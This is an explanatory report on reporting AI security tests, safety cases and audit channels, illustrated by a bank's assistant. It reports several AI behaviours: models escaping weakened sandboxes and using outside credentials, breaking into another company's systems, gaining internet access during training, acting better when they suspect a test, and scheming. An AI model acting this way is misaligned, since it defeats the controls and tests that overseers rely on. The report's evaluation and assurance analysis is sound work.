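Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

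OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers, SecureBio, later ran both models on a harder version that requires the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. The easier version may not have been able to detect the improvement. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its system card, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for using the easier one, but the difference in results is a good reason for reports to record the exact form of a test.

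The sample is small and more than a year old. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that already reported in unusual detail, so typical practice at the time was probably worse. All three helped write STREAM, which had not yet come out when the companies published these cards. The results therefore show which details companies tended to leave out without a list to follow, but they can't show whether STREAM has since helped.

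### What security tests need in addition

McCaslin and colleagues say that meeting their standard is not enough for red teaming, though they expect many of the criteria to apply. Most do apply to an attack on the bank's assistant. A reader still needs the threat model, the limit set in advance, the number of test items, the grading method, the exact version, the active safeguards and the uncertainty. The criteria about answer formats matter less, because attacks don't involve multiple-choice answers. The human comparison needs adapting, because it's often more useful to compare the system with its previous version or with itself when its safeguards are off.

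The main additions are details about the attacker. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, whereas an attacker adapts each attempt to the system's earlier responses. The result depends on the attackers' skill, time, tools, knowledge of the defences and number of attempts, so unskilled or hurried attackers can make a vulnerable system look resilient.

Testers also have to describe the system around the model. A full report would include how much information leaked and how soon staff noticed, where the test was realistic enough to measure these.

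### The minimum entry for one test

An entry for a single security test can be quite short. The bank's might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| System version and configuration | Assistant release 4.2 on the supplier's January model; can read balances but not move money |
| Safeguards switched on | Content filter on; fraud monitoring off |
| Threat model | Outside fraudster who wants other customers' details |
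| Attacker's access and effort | Ordinary customer login; two testers for one afternoon, with software that sends prompts automatically |
| Goals and attempts | 40 customers' accounts, 100 attempts on each; 60 attempts succeeded, exposing 22 accounts |
| How success was judged | A script flagged replies containing account details; a person checked every flagged reply and 200 others |
| Uncertainty | 1.5 per cent of attempts, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.2 to 1.9 if attempts were independent; 52 successes used one trick |
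| Baseline | 9 per cent with the content filter off |
| Date | 14 January 2027 |

Readers can identify what the testers attacked from the version and configuration, but often not from the product name alone. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). One name can also cover several versions. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, only a month after Mythos Preview launched, a newer version of it completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

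Testers should also check the configuration they report instead of copying it from the plan. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

Safeguards can greatly change the result. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so those results describe the model alone, not what a customer would encounter. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that simple protective measures cut how often Claude models reached outside a weakened sandbox by up to 96 per cent. A reader who was wrong about whether such measures were on could misjudge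 the rate by a factor of 25.

The threat model tells a reader which dangers the test left out, such as a dishonest employee in the bank's case.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a good example of how to report access and effort in its summary of tests on Opus 5.5. It had access through the developer interface for 10 business days and tested the model's abilities on five tasks. It also lists questions it did not try to answer, such as whether the model has particular alignment properties. Limits on effort matter because they can hide what a stronger attacker would achieve. Shah reports that the UK's AI Security Institute capped some of its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The institute acknowledged that this understates what the models can do, and has used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments.

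The entry needs to report success rates by goal as well as by attempt. Only 1.5 per cent of the bank's attempts succeeded, but more than half of the targeted accounts leaked at least once, and the second figure is the relevant one for a fraudster who can keep trying.

The rule for judging success can affect the reported rate as much as the system's behaviour does. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. Two testers could report very different rates from the same runs, depending on which of these events they counted.

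Readers can easily overlook the uncertainty in a percentage from a small test. The newer Mythos Preview completed the institute's harder simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 10 to 60 per cent. The bank made far more attempts, so its calculated range is much narrower. But 52 of its 60 successes came from one trick, so those attempts were not really independent and the true uncertainty is wider than the calculated range.

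Readers can compare the result with the baseline. In the bank's case, the comparison shows that the filter stops most of the attacks that would otherwise work. The baseline also shows how exposed customers would be if someone got around the filter. The date shows how old the result is.

### Checking a published example

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2 come from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, 5.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5, 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

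A news article is naturally less detailed than a system card, but many executives will see results in roughly this form. Against the minimum entry, the reported figures look like this:

| Field | In the article? | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| System version and configuration | Partly | Model names and a weakened sandbox, but no settings or tools |
| Safeguards switched on | No | |
| Threat model | Partly | The danger is the model itself breaking out to finish a task; there is no outside attacker |
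| Access and effort | No | No limit on time or computing |
| Goals and attempts | Partly | More than 1,800 scenarios, but not how often each model tried each one |
| How success was judged | Partly | What counted, but not who or what did the judging |
| Uncertainty | No | |
| Baseline | Yes | Four other Claude models |
| Date | Partly | The month of release, but not of the test |

A reader can estimate some of the uncertainty that the figures leave out. If each model ran each of 1,800 scenarios once, Mythos 5.2 used outside material in about 56 of them and Opus 5.5 in about 59. A gap of three or four scenarios could easily be chance, so the figures are not good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 used outside material in about 700 scenarios, and the fall from there to Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance. All five models are Anthropic's and apparently faced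 the same test, so the comparison also avoids many of the objections to comparing success rates from different tests.

The 3.1 per cent is still a poor guide to how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The scenarios were unusually tempting, which should push the rate up. But Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. An entry for this test should therefore report how often the model voiced such suspicion, and whether the rate of the behaviour differed in the scenarios where it did not.

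## The view that reports should make a reasoned argument

Even with a complete set of measurements, someone has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. The bank's testers extracted another customer's details in 1.5 per cent of their attempts. The bank might accept that rate if its fraud monitoring would lock an attacker out after a few tries, but not if an attacker could keep trying. Whoever approves the launch relies on reasoning like this, and supporters of safety cases want that person to write it down.

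A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since used it in other fields, including car making and healthcare.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the argument for using it with AI starts from the modest requirement that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release. A company that releases a model because it did well in tests assumes that the tests resemble real attacks, that the testers tried hard enough and that nobody overlooked a worse danger. Readers can challenge these assumptions only if the company states them. If it does, a director who doubts the conclusion can point to the step in the argument that she rejects.

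Reports also need a reasoned argument because no formula can combine different kinds of evidence into one result. According to *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, OpenAI now thinks that fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial testing are more convincing together than any one of them alone. But someone still has to argue how a success rate, a month of incident records and a tester's opinion bear on the decision.

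A safety case should also list what would overturn it, as Measure 7.2 of the EU Code requires of its signatories. The bank would then know before launch which events should lead it to retest or withdraw the assistant.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The top claim is usually too broad to prove directly, so a safety case breaks it down into claims specific enough for evidence to support. An argument is the reasoning that connects one level of claims to the next. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or its evidence.

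The bank's top claim might be that outsiders cannot use the assistant to steal many customers' details. Its staff could divide this into three smaller claims: the content filter blocks most attempts, fraud monitoring locks out anyone who keeps trying, and staff can switch the assistant off quickly. Goemans and colleagues call this decomposition. Decomposition works only if the smaller claims cover every way the top claim could fail, so the staff would have to state that assumption as a claim too.

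The bank would use its test result to support the claim about the filter. This would treat two testers with one afternoon as a stand-in for real fraudsters, a step called substitution, and the bank would have to claim that real fraudsters are no more skilled or persistent than the testers. A fraudster who could spend a month on the attack would be a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that claim.

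The claim about fraud monitoring has no supporting evidence, because the testers had switched the monitoring off. The bank's table of measurements recorded that setting, but a reader could easily miss it. A safety case makes the problem obvious, because it shows that one of the three claims the conclusion depends on has no evidence.

### One branch of a cyber-misuse template

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for a company that wants to argue that its model gives attackers no dangerous help. One branch runs from that broad claim down to the test results:

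| Claim | Support | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate claims about familiar and new kinds of attack | New kinds of attack could do harm before anyone responds |
| It cannot make a technically minded amateur as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | Risk research and outside experts, who help choose the scenarios | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
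| A model that fails the chosen hacking exercises would be little help in a real attack | Trials with people of known skill; expert judgement | Evaluators may choose exercises the model does badly on |
| The model scored below the apprentice's level | Test results; independent review | Someone may have run or interpreted the test wrongly |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of their effort; extra training on the tasks | Attackers may have better training data; the model may hide its ability |

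The exercises are "capture the flag" contests, in which the player must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. They are easy to score, because the player either finds the text or does not. It is harder to show that they resemble an attack on a power station. The template says that people of different skill levels would ideally take the same exercises, but that volunteers in a study may not be as motivated as real attackers.

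The company starts with the attacks that need the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model unable to help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern for other attacks. That is debatable, because a tool that is useless to an amateur can still save an expert a lot of time.

The template sets no numerical limit on risk, on the grounds that a number would suggest more precision than current methods allow. It also leaves the acceptable level of risk for others to decide, because that level depends partly on the system's benefits.

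The template dates from November 2024, when companies could mostly argue that their models lacked the ability to do serious harm. Since then, models such as Claude Mythos Preview have become much better at hacking, and OpenAI's models have broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. A company with a leading model can now seldom rule out cyber risk by arguing that the model is incapable of causing harm. Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives. A company could argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm (a control argument), or that the model would behave well even if it could do harm (a trustworthiness argument).

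### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) use all of these kinds of argument in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to reporting on models that a company's own staff use. These models may be more capable than any on the market, and outsiders know little about them. For instance, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it.

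The guide deals with two dangers: a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative, and an employee who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each, the company discusses three factors:

- **Means:** whether the model or employee has the ability to do the harm, including the ability to do it unnoticed.
- **Motive:** whether the model or employee is inclined to do it.
- **Opportunity:** whether access limits, monitoring and other safeguards leave a chance to do it undetected.

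Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to fail first, as models improve. They consider arguments about opportunity strongest when the company regularly attacks its own controls. They think arguments about motive will matter most in the long run, although models can sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims. They want companies to use all three, so that one new discovery does not invalidate the whole case.

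The bank could use the same scheme for its fraudster, but it should assume the fraudster has a motive. Its case would then have to rest on what a fraudster can do and what the bank's controls would allow.

The guide asks a company to argue that internal use of its model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and other tools already available to the public. The company does not have to show that the model poses no risk. This standard is practical, but the baseline can rise whenever a competitor releases something more dangerous.

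Three questions determine when the company reports:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than any the company has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a type of training that makes bad motives harder to rule out. If the answer is no, the company owes nothing beyond its usual legal reports.
2. Is the previous safety case still valid? An increase in means, motive or opportunity calls for an update, and so does a serious incident that nobody foresaw. The company has 14 days to provide it, and can limit it to the affected parts if the rest of the case still holds.
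3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company reports again even if little has changed, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

According to the guide, a company should also present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and state how uncertain it is, with bounds where possible. If it leaves out a kind of evidence listed in the guide, it should explain why, so that readers can tell a sensible omission from an oversight. Delaney and colleagues give the example of METR, which skipped some sabotage tests on OpenAI's GPT-5 and explained that the model was not capable enough for them to be necessary.

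Full details of the tests go in a technical annex, so that other developers can repeat them and auditors can check them. Details of the defences against employees go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use them to get around those defences. The guide also asks companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read what they publish.

A report's length should depend on how much the risk has grown since the last report. A routine quarterly report can mostly reaffirm the existing case and reuse expensive tests that are still valid. This keeps the work manageable, but it leaves the company to judge whether its old tests still apply.

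### How far companies have adopted safety cases

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading developers referred to safety cases in their risk policies, but that few organisations used them and practice was inconsistent. It cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described worked in practice. Other research found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. A company without such a system could leave its safety case unchanged after an incident that contradicts it.

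OpenAI has since gone further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines did not cover use by staff or the public.

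On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases, and described its safeguards from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

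The reasons for thinking a model safe change from one stage to the next. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour. Staff then use the model for ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, notes that the company regards this as a major change in risk. The safety argument can no longer rest mainly on isolation, so before staff get this access OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Before a public release, it tests further, brings in outsiders for its most capable models and reviews the warnings that arose during staff use.

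A safety case written for research would therefore be a poor basis for a release, even if the model had not changed. The same applies to the bank if it tests its assistant on staff and then opens it to customers.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show how events can undermine a claim. The company concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that isolation alone would not contain its most capable models. On 20 September, another model gained limited internet access during training. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. This incident would have weakened a claim that OpenAI would end an escape quickly more than a claim that it would detect one. The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time people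 take to decide.

The reviews have some force if OpenAI is willing to hold a model back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and describing its work to users. The decision shows that a safety concern can stop a release at OpenAI, but not that a written safety case led the company to hold this model back.

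OpenAI's leaders have proposed a similar demand for all companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. The leaders left open who would enforce this.

### Authors who already believe the conclusion

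The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the system. They may look harder for evidence that the system is safe than for evidence that it isn't, or stop looking once they have enough to make their case. One detailed outside review shows the kind of thing they can miss.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It then used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both.

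*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praised the safety case for being unusually open about its reasoning but found large gaps in it. DeepMind did not define "severe harm". It said the case covered internal use, which could mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also listed several defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) without estimating how serious they were or explaining why it could accept them.

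The reviewers also looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Nobody needed to hide anything in either case, because ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike update caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone, which is enough to weaken the claim that severe harm requires stealth.

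Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that mattered, that Gemini lacked the abilities in real use. An author who already thinks the model is safe can easily miss the difference between the two claims.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they had little contact with DeepMind. They also applied the standards of a release decision to a document that may have been only exploratory research. The undefined terms are still a problem, but these limits make the review weak evidence about how DeepMind decides what to release.

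Supporters of safety cases reply that a company can appoint people to argue against its safety case. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own view of the dangers before reading the developer's or discussing it with each other, so that they do not all make the same mistake. They also wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that a safety case fails. They criticised the use of test results in one, the reliance on human oversight in another, and the lack of evidence about how the company manages safety in the third. At the bank, the fraud team could write the case against launching the assistant for the board to read alongside the case in favour.

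OpenAI's September guidelines call for people inside the company to challenge the safety case for a training run. Several senior managers should review it, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The reviewers would include research leaders, who have reasons to want the run to continue. OpenAI tries to offset this by making the managers in charge of a run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews. It has also arranged for an outside group, Apollo Research, to test four specific claims about whether its models would secretly work against the company, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Outsiders have less to lose by rejecting a claim, so their challenge is worth more than a counterargument that the safety case's own writers chose and answered.

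### The work of checking a long argument

Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for a single round of review. Six people worked roughly one day a week for three months, so the same team working full time could have finished in about three weeks. That is still a long time for a company in a hurry to release a model, and few boards could carry out a comparable review. A director may have to rely on a one-page summary of the case and on someone else's assurance that the full version is sound.

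Doubt also accumulates in a long argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims and a reader is 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. The system may still be safe if one claim is false, but the argument no longer shows that it is. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggest that future authors could attach probabilities instead.

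Reusable templates can reduce the work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for recurring problems, such as what to argue when a model changes or when nobody agrees on the right answer to a test question. It also proposes software to help developers build and update a case, a separate tool for regulators or accredited outsiders to check it, and a registry where oversight bodies can compare approved cases. A reviewer who knows the template can go straight to the parts that differ. Reviewers can also save work by returning a weak case early. Barrett and colleagues suggest that, with closer contact, they could have rejected DeepMind's case at the start and asked for the missing information.

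However, mistakes in a template are passed on to the reports that copy it. Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety engineering and law, found one in the template by Goemans and colleagues. The template includes the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connects this claim to the evidence for it. The evidence consists of plans to watch for new attacks and respond to them, which might limit the damage but do not show that the risk is absent. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into fixed rules, because the method is supposed to suit each system and the place where people use it.

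### Whether the method suits general-purpose AI

Traditional safety cases rely on a stable design. For an aircraft control system, for example, engineers specify what the system should do, work out how its parts could fail and test it against the specification. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers have no full specification to test against, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Even a sound case can quickly go out of date, since the supplier could replace the model the day after the bank approves the case.

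Feakins and colleagues think safety cases can work for AI, but that AI researchers have borrowed the form without enough of the engineering behind it. Many of the proposed safety cases start once a model exists and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that the tests are only one part of the argument. A safety case added at the end can become what they call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company has already made. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documents before training continues, which partly answers this objection because a company can still change how it trains the model at that point.

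The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection, according to Feakins and colleagues: he thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Companies can act on both points by gathering the evidence first and showing it to people outside the project before anyone writes the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors review a company's raw test results as well as its safety cases, which would let them notice results missing from the safety cases.

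The best way to deal with systems that keep changing is to state explicitly when the case no longer holds. Barrett and colleagues want each case to describe what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are often trying to build the abilities that would undermine it. Goemans and colleagues would add written procedures for revising the case and for taking the system offline quickly. They also admit that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product, so the conditions should be specific enough for someone else to check. For the bank, these might be a new model from the supplier, a confirmed leak of any customer's details, or an attack success rate above the limit it set for launch. The assistant already exceeds that limit, and the bank should not use fraud monitoring to argue that the case still holds until someone has tested the monitoring.

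## The view that reports should fit existing assurance and audit

A safety case would be new to most of the bank's directors, but boards already read accountants' opinions, suppliers' certificates and the results of penetration tests that a supervisor has overseen. Supporters of this view want the bank to report attacks on its assistant through these channels instead of building a separate system for AI.

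### The case for using existing channels

An audit finding comes with arrangements that a technical report often lacks. Someone independent of the responsible manager writes it, a named person must fix the problem by a set date, and the auditors come back to check. Directors know how to use these arrangements and what an overdue finding means.

Using the same channels also lets a board compare AI with its other risks. If the assistant's results arrive in a separate report with its own scale, a director can't easily tell whether to spend money on the assistant or on an ageing payments system. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has taken a similar position. Under the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, AI is not a separate category of risk. Examiners look at how it changes the operational,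 compliance and credit risks that a bank already manages. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI.)

Others in banking favour building on what exists. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have usable tools even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. Breeden and Woods, senior officials at the Bank of England, told the Chancellor in April 2026 that most participants in the Bank's AI roundtables did not yet see a need for detailed AI-specific rules. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, so their preference is weak evidence that the existing ones are good enough.

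Supervisors have already started to ask about AI through these channels. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for US state regulators has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. Federal regulators are asking banks whether they can track and audit AI agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026). A bank that already keeps its test results in its audit files can answer such questions quickly.

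### The three lines of responsibility

Large organisations commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines. At the bank, the first line is the team that runs the assistant and owns the risks it creates. The second line is the risk, compliance and security staff who set limits and monitor that team. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks whether the first two lines are managing the risk properly.

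Schuett (2023), in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI*, argues that AI companies could use this model to find risks that nobody is managing. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that a company's research team could answer to the chief executive. Risk managers, along with legal, technical safety and security staff, would answer to the board or its risk committee, and internal audit would answer to the board or its audit committee.

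A director reading a resilience report should find out which line the testers belong to. If they work for the head of product, the report is that team's account of its own system, however skilled the testers are. Testers who work for the head of security are more independent, but that department may have chosen the content filter they are attacking. Internal auditors seldom need to attack the system themselves. They can check that the scope was sensible, the raw log supports the findings and the board summary reflects them, and they can hire specialists to repeat an attack.

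Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, favour combining a permanent chief audit executive with outside specialists. The company can then keep its most sensitive information with its own staff and still get expertise it lacks. Internal auditors are part of the company, unlike the outside assessors some AI companies now host, so their independence depends heavily on the board that appoints them.

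Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. An audit of the model might check whether filters still block harmful answers under attack. This gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive and goes out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Findings about logging, access controls and incident response stay valid longer, and findings about who can stop a release stay valid longest because these arrangements seldom change. The bank's auditors could therefore check once a year who has the authority to switch off the assistant, but they would need new attack results whenever the supplier changed the model.

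AI companies have so far bought assurance mainly for specific technical claims, such as capability test results or security certificates. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance covers company-wide governance or whether a company follows its own safety framework.

### Measure 8.1 of the EU Code

The EU Code requires its signatories to assign responsibilities that closely resemble the three lines. Under Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work of managing it, and who provides assurance about that work. The Code presumes that a company has done this if it makes the following arrangements, as appropriate for its risks:

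- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives in charge of activities such as research and product development own the risks that those activities create.
- At least one executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors the management of risk.
- Someone such as a chief audit executive gives the board assurance, with help from an internal audit function and, where appropriate, from outsiders.

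Small companies can meet the measure more simply, for example by having the board itself assess the arrangements periodically.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets these rules and turns them into priorities and a checklist for companies. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it finds that measure most in need of clarification. It considers the Code's purpose as well as its wording, and applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the idea that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. On that reading, a large company would struggle to defend an audit function that appeared on its organisation chart but did no auditing.

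Measure 8.2 matters too, because it requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor who can't see the raw test log, or lacks the resources to run the model again, can only check paperwork.

However, the assurance in Measure 8.1 covers whether the company's processes and measures for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. Directors could receive a favourable opinion on all of these without learning how often attacks succeed. To find out, they would have to ask the auditors to cover test results as well.

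### What certificates and audit opinions cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. A certification body checks that an organisation has a working management system, with a policy, risk assessments, internal audits and a procedure for correcting problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between. Attack results are among the records an auditor might ask for, along with the bank's plan for testing the assistant and evidence that someone acted on the results. The standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so two banks could both hold the certificate even if attacks succeeded a hundred times more often at one than at the other.

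A SOC 2 report, common among software suppliers, contains an accountant's opinion on a supplier's controls. It always covers security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria in 2017 and revised the guidance on applying them in 2022. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and their results.

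The SOC 2 guidance mentions penetration tests as one way for a company to check its controls, and AI red teaming could serve the same purpose. But the supplier decides which system its SOC 2 report describes. A report on the data centres and staff logins of the bank's supplier would be useful, but it would not cover whether a customer can trick the model.

Accountants in many countries use ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard from 2013, to give assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. The standard governs how an accountant checks a subject, or someone's statement about it, against suitable criteria, and isn't specific to AI or security. The bank could state that testers made 4,000 attempts under certain conditions and that 60 succeeded, and hire an accountant to check that statement.

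For limited assurance, the accountant would do limited work, mostly asking questions and looking for inconsistencies, and would conclude that they had found nothing to suggest the statement was materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would need enough evidence to give a positive opinion that the statement was correct in all material respects. That might mean tracing the 60 successes back to the raw log, reviewing a sample of the judge's verdicts and confirming which safeguards were on. "Independently assured" in a board summary could refer to either level, so the summary should name which one.

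Even reasonable assurance on this statement wouldn't mean that the assistant was safe. The accountant could give a clean opinion because the statement is correct that 60 attacks succeeded, even though that is 15 times the bank's limit of 1 success in 1,000 attempts. To get an opinion on resilience itself, the bank would have to supply a criterion for it, such as that limit.

### Bank model validation

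Banks also have their own way of checking the mathematical models they use for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan. Validators who are independent enough to be objective check whether a model works as expected and where it fails. US regulators replaced their main guidance on this in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as examining a model's design and assumptions, comparing its output with what actually happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. Validators need the expertise to criticise a model and the standing to get it changed. Internal audit generally judges whether their work was rigorous rather than repeating it.

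Attack results would fit well into such a file, but the US guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice issued with the guidance, explains that they are excluded because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical model for approving loans but not the bank's assistant. It is also unenforceable, and regulators aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

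The OCC partly filled this gap in November with its framework for examiners. The framework groups testing, documentation, supplier checks and internal audit under assurance, as sources of evidence that controls continue to work. Red-team results belong under that heading. The resilience heading covers whether a bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure, and keep critical services running. Examiners give more weight to what a system can do than to how advanced it is, so the assistant would probably attract closer attention if it could move money.

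According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for AI and Autonomous Agents in Banking* (2026), the OCC, like APRA, recognises that checking these systems at a single moment may not be enough. But the framework is for examiners and creates no new requirements, so a bank can't present it as a standard it has met.

UK guidance makes no such exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. One of its five principles is independent validation. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describes the principles as covering all types of model, and the PRA discussed how they apply to AI with 21 firms in October 2025. A large UK bank may therefore have to explain how it validated an AI assistant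 that the US guidance excludes.

Validators have traditionally checked whether a model gives good answers to ordinary inputs. To cover resilience, they would also need a threat model, and some would have to learn to attack the system or hire people who can.

| Instrument | What a favourable result means | What the bank might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation has a working system for managing AI | How often attacks succeed |
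| SOC 2, Type 1 | The supplier's controls were well designed on one date | Whether the controls work |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | The controls worked over a period | Whether the report covers attacks on the model |
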